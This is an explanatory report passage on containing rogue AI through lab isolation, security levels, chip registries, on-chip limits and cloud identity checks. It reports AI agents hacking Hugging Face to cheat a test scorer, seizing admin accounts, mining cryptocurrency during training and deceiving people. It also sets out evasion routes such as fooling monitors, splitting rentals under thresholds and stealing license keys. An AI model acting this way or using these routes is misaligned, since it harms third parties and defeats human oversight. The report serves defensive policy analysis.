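The limits also have to cover every path out. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face from test machines that had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal service for downloading software, which could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, high-risk jobs may no longer reach the internet directly or through another system, although some can use a tightly controlled service that stores copies of web pages. Two independent sets of controls enforce these rules, one around each test machine and one around the whole cluster, so a single flaw shouldn't open a way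 out.

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Joshua Saxe, who thinks OpenAI probably should have "air gapped" the test environment (cut it off from all other networks). Air gapping is easier for a test environment than for a research cluster, where employees and AI agents move code and data in and out all day.

### RAND's security levels

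Security specialists often rate how well a developer protects its weights on a five-level scale. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attackers that the developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
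| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, in most of their top-priority operations |

The leading developers were at roughly SL3 in 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A year earlier, Thiergart had guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some were much lower. Companies don't publish their levels, so these are outsiders' judgments. Even SL3 may be too high an estimate, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began.

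The scale was designed with human attackers in mind. An AI may run as thousands of copies, each with legitimate access to a different part of the system, whereas a human insider has only one set of permissions. It may also have skills that few criminals have. OpenAI's agents found and exploited several previously unknown software flaws within days. A developer that has prepared for criminals and disloyal employees could therefore face an attacker that is closer to a state hacking agency and is already inside its network.

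Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working toward SL5, expects it to involve air gaps and much simpler software, since every extra component gives attackers another target. It is unclear whether a company could still serve customers at that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements, which are intended to be compatible with productive research. Thiergart believes that no design could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

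### Training chips that mined cryptocurrency

An AI can also misuse its developer's chips without leaving the data center. ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, did so during training, as the team reports in *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

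The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside hacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither.

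ROME was undergoing reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *Let It Flow* treats the mining as a side effect of this process. It doesn't give the number of chips involved or the amount mined, so the case is evidence that diversion happens but is little help in estimating how much compute an AI could divert without being caught.

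The team's first warning came from network traffic rather than from the training curves. Mining for profit requires contact with the outside world, but an AI that used the same chips to run extra copies of itself might not send any data outside.

### METR's findings at four companies

METR studied whether agents could set up such hidden copies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

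METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

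The companies' monitoring also varied in quality. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, whereas current models have to work through hard problems in written reasoning, which a company can monitor. METR concluded that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

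METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its reassuring findings also apply only once a company is investigating, and a company may take a long time to start.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could cheat.

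The agents ran on hardware under OpenAI's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs its models' commands on isolated virtual computers in the cloud. From there the agents broke into other companies' systems and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and inside a customer's application at the cloud company Modal. The agents gained data and further access from those systems, but the models kept running in OpenAI's research environment.

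The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack had produced little that helped with cheating. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI, fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

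OpenAI's own response took much longer:

| Date in 2026 | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff take the internal software service offline after the agents' activity crashes it |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
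| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and attack Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to a research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Staff cut outgoing connections, remove 22 administrator accounts that agents created and discover the link to Hugging Face |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all workloads using this family of models and locked their weights |
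| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | Staff find and shut down another version from the same family |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observations and the decision to stop the tests, though the agents weren't trying hard to avoid human attention. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed altering their records, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer. An AI that was hiding from people might have continued for longer before being stopped.

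Once OpenAI treated the problem as urgent, it shut down most of the activity within days, which fits METR's conclusion. It could do so because it controlled the machines.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The system wasn't running on these tests at the time. The company has also improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, which makes the incident easier to detect in retrospect.

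### Counting chip-hours and approving jobs

A developer could look for hidden deployments by accounting for every chip-hour. Scheduling software records which job each chip is assigned to, and separate meters could record which chips are busy. The developer could then investigate any busy chip with no approved job. The accounts would have to be very accurate, however. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 provided about 42 million H100-equivalent hours a day. If repairs, idle time and errors left 1% of those hours unexplained, a rogue AI could use 17,400 H100-equivalents without being noticed. The developer would also have to keep the records outside the cluster, since agents with administrator access to it might be able to alter records stored there.

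This kind of accounting probably wouldn't have caught ROME or OpenAI's agents, because both used computing power that their developers had assigned to them, for an approved training run and an approved test. To catch misuse inside an approved job, the developer has to check what the job is doing, for instance by monitoring the agents' reasoning or comparing a training run's progress with the progress its chips should allow. A complete list of running models would still have helped OpenAI find the last version before July 29.

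Requiring human approval for large jobs would make it harder for an AI to start training a successor. But if the rule applied only to jobs of more than 1,000 chips, an AI could start 20 jobs of 900 chips each. The developer would also need to limit the total number of chips each project and account could use. Approval helps only if people understand what they are approving. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, far too many to review one by one. People also need to understand what happened before they approve a restart. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, before the leaders of its response understood the significance of the agents' message board.

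### Shutting down in time

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the speed limit on outgoing data. At 100 gigabits per second, K3's file could be sent out 14 times before the deadline. At 10 megabits per second, only 2.25 gigabytes, about 0.14% of the file, could be sent. A slow connection therefore gives people time to decide, provided an alert reaches them soon after the transfer starts.

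The shutdown also has to work without the AI's cooperation. A command that is sent through the cluster's management software may fail if agents have gained control of that software, as they did at OpenAI on July 19. Separate equipment that can cut the power and network links would avoid this problem, as long as no AI agent could reach its controls.

Investigators may need AI of their own to keep up. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A developer investigating its own model would also need to have a different model ready before the emergency, one it had reason to trust.

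Stopping a job is expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The expense gives a company a reason to keep a suspicious job running until it has strong evidence of a problem, which would give a rogue AI more time to copy its weights or gain control of more machines.

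## Tracking AI chips and building limits into them

A developer can list the machines in its own data centers and cut their power. Nobody has such a list for the rest of the world's AI chips, so authorities searching for an escaped AI wouldn't know which owners to contact. A chip registry would provide the list, and location checks would help confirm that it is accurate. Limits built into the chips could stop a machine without its owner's help.

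### What a registry would record

A registry would give each AI chip a unique identifier and record who has it, from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rates registries as feasible in the near term. It helps that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023. A full record might look like this:

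| Stage | What the registry would record | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The chip's identifier, model and factory | Make chips off the books |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | Swap chips between servers |
| Sale or export | The buyer, its owners and the destination | Buy through a front company |
| Installation | The data center and the number of chips | Send the servers on to another country |
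| Use | Results of inspections and location checks | Show inspectors copied serial numbers |
| Resale or repair | The new owner, or the replacement chip | Report a working chip as broken |
| Scrap | Proof of destruction | Sell the chip instead |

Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 quotes an investigation into smugglers who had sent servers to China. When the smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, they duplicated the serial numbers and attached them to other servers. A secret key inside the chip is harder to copy than a label, and Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100.

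Comparing entries can also expose a false one. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Without a registry, even the manufacturer can struggle to find its chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

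### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took:

- Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,200 kilometers round trip, and the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in China. It is probably much closer than 600 kilometers, because signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs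 time to sign.

A slow reply proves much less, since the cause could be a distant chip, a busy network or an owner deliberately delaying the signal. A chip can seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone extracts its key and lets a computer near the landmark answer for it. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

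The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, though Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart. Investigators would still need the registry's address or a search on the ground to find the building.

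### Limits inside the chip

Ansari uses a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working system or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" means that engineers could build one without new fundamental research, "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. In April 2026, none of the proposed on-chip limits reached the top step:

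| Mechanism | What already exists | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Security hardware in the H100 that could sign replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Metering | Counters in the H100 that track operations for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licenses | Chips that verify signed software; Intel processors with features that a license unlocks | Near-term on existing security hardware; requires R&D to withstand hostile states |
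| Restricted networking | Fast links among nearby chips, with no enforced limit beyond them | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
| Off-switches and remote disabling | Circuit designs | Requires R&D; remote disabling is also politically speculative |

The most detailed design combines a meter, a license and an off-switch. Engineers would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A signed license adds to the allowance. If the allowance runs out, the block stops the circuits it controls and the chip fails. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

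An alternative design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. This is easier to protect against tampering, but one flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Adapting the H100's existing counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary because software can reach the counters.

Refusing to renew a chip's license doesn't stop the chip until the current license expires. If licenses last 30 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, a rogue AI can keep using each chip for an average of 15 days after renewals stop. Shorter licenses would reduce this delay, but they would also make every legitimate user more dependent on the licensing service.

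In a milder scheme, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, a chip whose license expires drops to 1% of its computing performance. This might barely affect a small rogue AI. Eight H100s running a trillion-parameter model take about 19 milliseconds per step to read the weights and 0.004 milliseconds per copy to do the arithmetic. The limit would raise the arithmetic to 0.4 milliseconds per copy, so the server could in theory still run more than 40 copies, each at full speed. The limit would have to slow the memory too to prevent this.

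One proposal would limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when communicating with chips outside an authorized group. At that speed, exchanging results would add months to training a trillion-parameter model, but only days if the machines exchanged them less often. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The limit would not hinder copies of a rogue AI that each fit within one authorized group.

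Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that four more years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Counting from April 2026, enough would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no law requiring location checks, but Congress was close to passing one. As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips for export. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed on-site audits, or certifications by an American company that it still controlled all its chips, so an exporter could comply without any technical check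 on a chip's location. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the work to require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed to include it in the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

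The act covers exports because its sponsors want to keep chips out of China. It would not require anyone to track chips in the United States, where most AI compute is.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Software location checks, which Ansari described as "near-term", have since come into use, though Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement.

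Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data center chips. Even if all of them were as fast as a GB300, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or little more than 1% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The large American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI chips, don't have to use Fleet Intelligence.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling to China shows that determined buyers can get around the existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

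Epoch AI arrived at this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the chips. This gave a median of 530,000. Nearly 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, so the estimate depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's missing chips really went to China.

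In the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold per year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then added chips that never pass through such sellers and got a median of 700,000 chips.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but both it and Epoch AI built on work by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Customs records provide more independent evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

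*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be roughly 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of old and new chips. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the estimate may include chips that arrived in 2026.

These chips got through controls that relied mostly on paperwork and occasional inspections, so location checks might reduce the losses. But a rogue AI would need far fewer chips than China's AI companies do. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. The 24 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost less than 1% of that. Epoch AI's cases include a student who handled six chips, and deals that small may never attract attention.

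### Tracking a rogue AI

Tracking would be most useful against a rogue AI that buys its own hardware. A registry could reveal that an unknown company had bought thousands of chips, or that its chips had stopped responding to location checks. Investigators who found the AI on one server could also use the registry to look up the owner's other sites, then ask the police or the power company to shut them down.

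A rogue AI can run on a lawful owner's machine without any chips being moved, so tracking chips would not reveal it. When Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from Canada to three other countries, all the chips stayed in place. Their registry entries would have been correct, they would have passed any location check, and their owners would have renewed their licenses as usual. The same is true inside a developer's data center and on rented machines, where only the cloud provider might notice that the customer is fake. Even a front company can pass every check if it buys chips legally and keeps them at the address it gave.

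Remote disabling has a similar weakness, because someone has to know which chips to disable. If investigators knew only that a rogue AI was somewhere among a country's servers, they would have to stop all of them or leave the AI running. If they knew exactly where it was, a cooperative owner could shut it down. Remote disabling is most useful when the owner is unreachable or is protecting the AI. But a hostile owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it, and protecting against this still requires years of research.

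### Chips already in use

Features built into new chips would be missing from the chips already sold. Even if every AI chip sold from the start of 2027 had an off-switch, which is sooner than the development estimates allow, companies would already have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents without one. If the world's total AI computing power then grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales, chips without off-switches would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

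Their number would fall much more slowly than their share. At that growth rate, 30 million of the 50 million chips would be less than a year old at the start of 2027. If chips last five years, those 30 million would stay in service until 2031, and together they would have more capacity than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A rogue AI needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain share, so it could use these older chips for years.

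Location checks could spread faster, because some existing chips need only a software update. Honest owners would install it, and a registry would show which chips had never reported in. Investigators could then focus on those chips.

Chip tracking would probably not cover gaming cards. Proposals for registries focus on the most advanced AI chips, and Fleet Intelligence monitors data center hardware. Shops sell gaming cards to anonymous customers, who often resell them. A rough estimate is that 100 million gaming computers have as much compute as 2 million H100s, about three times what smugglers are thought to have moved to China, though gaming cards are a poor substitute for a data center.

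### The off-switch as a target

A system that can stop millions of chips is a target for attack. If it uses licenses, the most valuable secret is the key that signs them. A rogue AI that stole this key could renew the licenses on its own chips indefinitely. If it could also block everyone else's renewals, it could shut down the chips of the companies and governments trying to contain it, removing their large advantage in hardware. In July 2026, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although a well-guarded signing key should be much harder to steal.

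Replacing a stolen signing key could be difficult. In the design with thousands of security blocks, the factory hardwires the public key used to check licenses into each chip so that nobody can change it later. Unless the designers had included spare keys, chips already in use would keep accepting licenses signed by the thief.

Splitting control among several governments would make it harder to steal enough keys to forge a license. If five governments hold keys and each license needs three signatures, a thief would have to steal three keys, and three governments would have to refuse to sign before any chips stopped. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery harder still, but any one government could then stop every chip, and so could an attacker who disabled that government's signing system. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote disabling because it would give whoever controlled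 the switch power over them. He also notes that nobody has worked out the details of shared control.

Longer licenses would limit the damage from an attack on the licensing service. With 30-day licenses and staggered renewals, about a third of chips would stop within 10 days of an attack, and the rest would keep running while engineers restored the service. But a rogue AI could also keep using its chips for up to 30 days after its renewals were withheld.

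## Checking the identity of cloud customers

A rogue AI that rents a server doesn't steal or move any chips, so the cloud provider may be the only company able to notice something wrong. Know-your-customer rules would require providers to find out who is renting from them. Banks have followed such rules for decades, but for cloud companies they are mostly still proposals, and those proposals were designed for human customers.

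### What a provider would have to do

A know-your-customer rule typically gives a provider five duties:

- Verify who the customer is and, if it is a company, who owns and controls it.
- Apply the checks, or stricter ones, to customers who use more than a set amount of compute.
- Keep records that investigators can use later.
- Report suspicious customers to the government.
- Suspend customers who turn out to be fake or dangerous.

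Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' rules to AI. They would measure the threshold in total operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. An H100 can perform at most 7.2×10^18 FLOP in an hour. Egan and Heim also argue that renting out compute is easier to control than selling chips, since a provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time.

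In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute. They want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. But they designed their scheme to catch the training of frontier models, and it excludes compute used to run finished models. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a rogue AI could run copies of itself on eight H100s for about 200 years before reaching it.

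### US law up to December 2026

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity rules for foreign cloud customers. Hackers had been renting American servers for their attacks and quickly moving to new ones, which made them hard to trace. In 2023 President Biden added a requirement to report foreigners' large AI training runs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined both requirements in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

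Under the proposal, providers would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses. They would have to verify identity only for foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners," meaning people who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. The requirements would also apply to free trials, and American providers would have to make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks.

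This would leave large gaps for a rogue AI. If it posed as an American, the provider would record its details but wouldn't have to verify them. The definition of a beneficial owner also covers only humans, so if an AI ran a company through a willing person, the company could accurately list that person as its owner.

The department had not finalized the rule by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order.

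Export controls left a different gap because they restricted where chips went, not who used them. The Bureau had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore lawfully rent one in another country. These companies had no need to hide who they were, so their rentals don't show that an impostor can beat identity checks.

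Congress has been working to close this gap. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Bureau regulate remote access directly, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Another bill, introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

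The Bureau acted before Congress did. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to any data center that they know will offer "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate who owns their customers.

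"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

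By Epoch AI's central estimate, 760 H100s could run about 11,400 digital workers, so a rogue AI could do a lot while staying below the threshold. A front company based in Delaware or Dublin, with no parent in a listed country, wouldn't count toward the threshold. The ownership checks might expose a crude front company, but they are meant to find Chinese owners.

### One rental, step by step

Suppose a rogue AI tries to rent three servers with eight H100s each, enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3. It already has money and keeps its weights in online storage.

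| Step | What the provider could check | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Identity documents, telephone number, a live video call | Stolen documents and a convincing fake face, or a human helper |
| Register as a company | Who owns and controls it | A front company with a human owner |
| Pay | Whether the bank account or card belongs to the customer | An account in the same name |
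| Order the servers | Whether the order exceeds the threshold | Several smaller orders |
| Log in | Whether the connection comes from the stated location | A computer in the right place to relay its traffic |
| Pass an account review | Whether the business exists and needs this much compute | A plausible business and someone to answer questions |

Many of these checks are not standard. When the Bureau asked about current practice in 2021, respondents said that providers normally required an email address, which an AI can get without help, and a means of payment.

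A provider can stop a rogue AI's rental most easily before any servers have started. If the provider lets new customers start at once and verifies them within three days, each false identity gives the AI up to three days of computing, which is enough time to make further copies of itself elsewhere.

A human helper could get the AI through every identity check, but the provider would then have a real person's name on file, and the police could question that person. An AI without helpers would have the most trouble with physical checks, such as a visit to the company's office or a code sent by post.

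### What banks' checks have achieved

Identity checks haven't kept criminals out of the banking system. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably about 0.2%. That figure also reflects how rarely police and courts pursue such cases, and it leaves out crimes that the checks deterred, so it isn't the failure rate of the checks.

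Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a more direct test, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity documents. The results are more than a decade old, but they are still relevant because a rogue AI would need an anonymous company for the second step in the table.

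Some banks have also neglected their duties. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses in 2024, the US Justice Department said the bank had failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume over about six years.

Cloud providers have one advantage over banks. A money launderer needs to fool the bank only until the money has moved on, but a rogue AI has to fool the provider for as long as it uses the server. The provider also still has the server when it discovers the fraud.

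### A threshold of 1,000 chips and 125 small rentals

If a rule required identity checks only for customers who rent 1,000 chips or more, a rogue AI could open 125 accounts and rent eight chips through each. It would then have 1,000 chips without any provider having to check its identity.

Splitting an order to stay under a 1,000-chip threshold barely hinders an AI that only runs copies of itself, because one eight-chip server can hold a capable model. It makes training a large successor harder, because the links between the servers are slow. The threshold is therefore more useful against training than against copying.

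Banks face the same problem with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones to avoid the report. This splitting is itself a crime, and banks must add up each customer's transactions for the day. Criminal penalties might deter people who are helping a rogue AI, but not the AI itself.

Adding up rentals is harder, because each provider sees only its own customers. If the AI spread its 125 accounts across 25 providers, each provider would see only five servers, or 40 chips. Egan and Heim recommend that providers cooperate to prevent this. The Bureau's November rule partly addresses the problem by counting linked data centers together, but it seems to count unlinked ones separately, so a Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s in each of several unlinked data centers.

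Providers that share information could look for accounts with the same payment source, address or IP address. If each of the AI's 125 accounts had a 5% chance of being caught each month, providers would almost certainly find at least one in the first month. If the accounts had nothing in common, the AI would lose about six servers a month, which it could easily replace. If they all drew on one bank account, the first discovery could expose the whole operation.

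### Whether anyone could lock down small rentals

Lowering the threshold to eight chips would force the AI to pass 125 identity checks instead of none. AI safety researchers disagree about whether governments could enforce such a rule. Some think it would be fairly easy, but others point out that many companies around the world rent out eight-chip servers and ask their customers few questions. One person in the debate reported renting three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check.

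The two sides may partly be talking about different amounts of hardware. Suppose small data centers hold 125,000 eight-chip servers and providers with 1% of them ignore the rule. The rule would protect nearly all the servers, but a rogue AI could still look for machines among the other 1,250, which would have 10,000 chips. Inspectors could find careless providers by posing as customers, as Findley and colleagues did to find careless company agents. Governments could then cut those providers off from new chips, a penalty that data centers already face under the November rule if they serve Chinese companies without a license.

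A threshold of eight chips would also affect university labs, startups and hobbyists. Eight H100s rent for roughly $20 to $32 an hour, so a student can afford an afternoon's experiment. A two-day identity check would inconvenience the student and might shut out someone without the right documents, but it would matter less to a company that rents servers for months.

Most companies and groups that responded to the Bureau in 2021 worried that compliance would be expensive. Some also warned that the threat of government restrictions on accounts would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. The Bureau left national identification numbers out of its 2024 proposal because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

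The i2Coalition, a hosting industry trade group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that customers' own certifications about their AI models should be enough to satisfy the duty to report large training runs. This would save honest customers and providers a lot of work, but a rogue AI could lie in its certification.

Stricter checks would also create a security risk. Thousands of providers would hold copies of passports and other documents, and a rogue AI that broke into one provider's systems could use the documents to open accounts with other providers.

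### After an alarm

Once a provider decides to act, it can stop a server within minutes. It could first block outgoing traffic so the AI can't send its weights or stolen data elsewhere. It could then save the server's disk and memory for investigators, lock the account, look for related accounts and warn other providers.

The decision itself is likely to take longer, because a false alarm could shut down a hospital or a business. A provider could reduce that risk by responding in stages. It might block new rentals and large outgoing transfers immediately, ask the customer for new proof of identity, and stop the servers if the customer doesn't answer satisfactorily within a few hours. The government would be slower under the 2024 proposal, because the Commerce Department would have to investigate before it could restrict a foreign customer's accounts.

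After a suspension, an AI that has stored its weights elsewhere can open another account and start again. How much computing it loses depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace:

- Share of time running = account lifetime ÷ (account lifetime + replacement time)

| Account lifetime | Share of time running if replacement takes 1 day | If replacement takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
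| 30 days | 97% | 75% |
| 3 days | 75% | 23% |
| 1 day | 50% | 9% |

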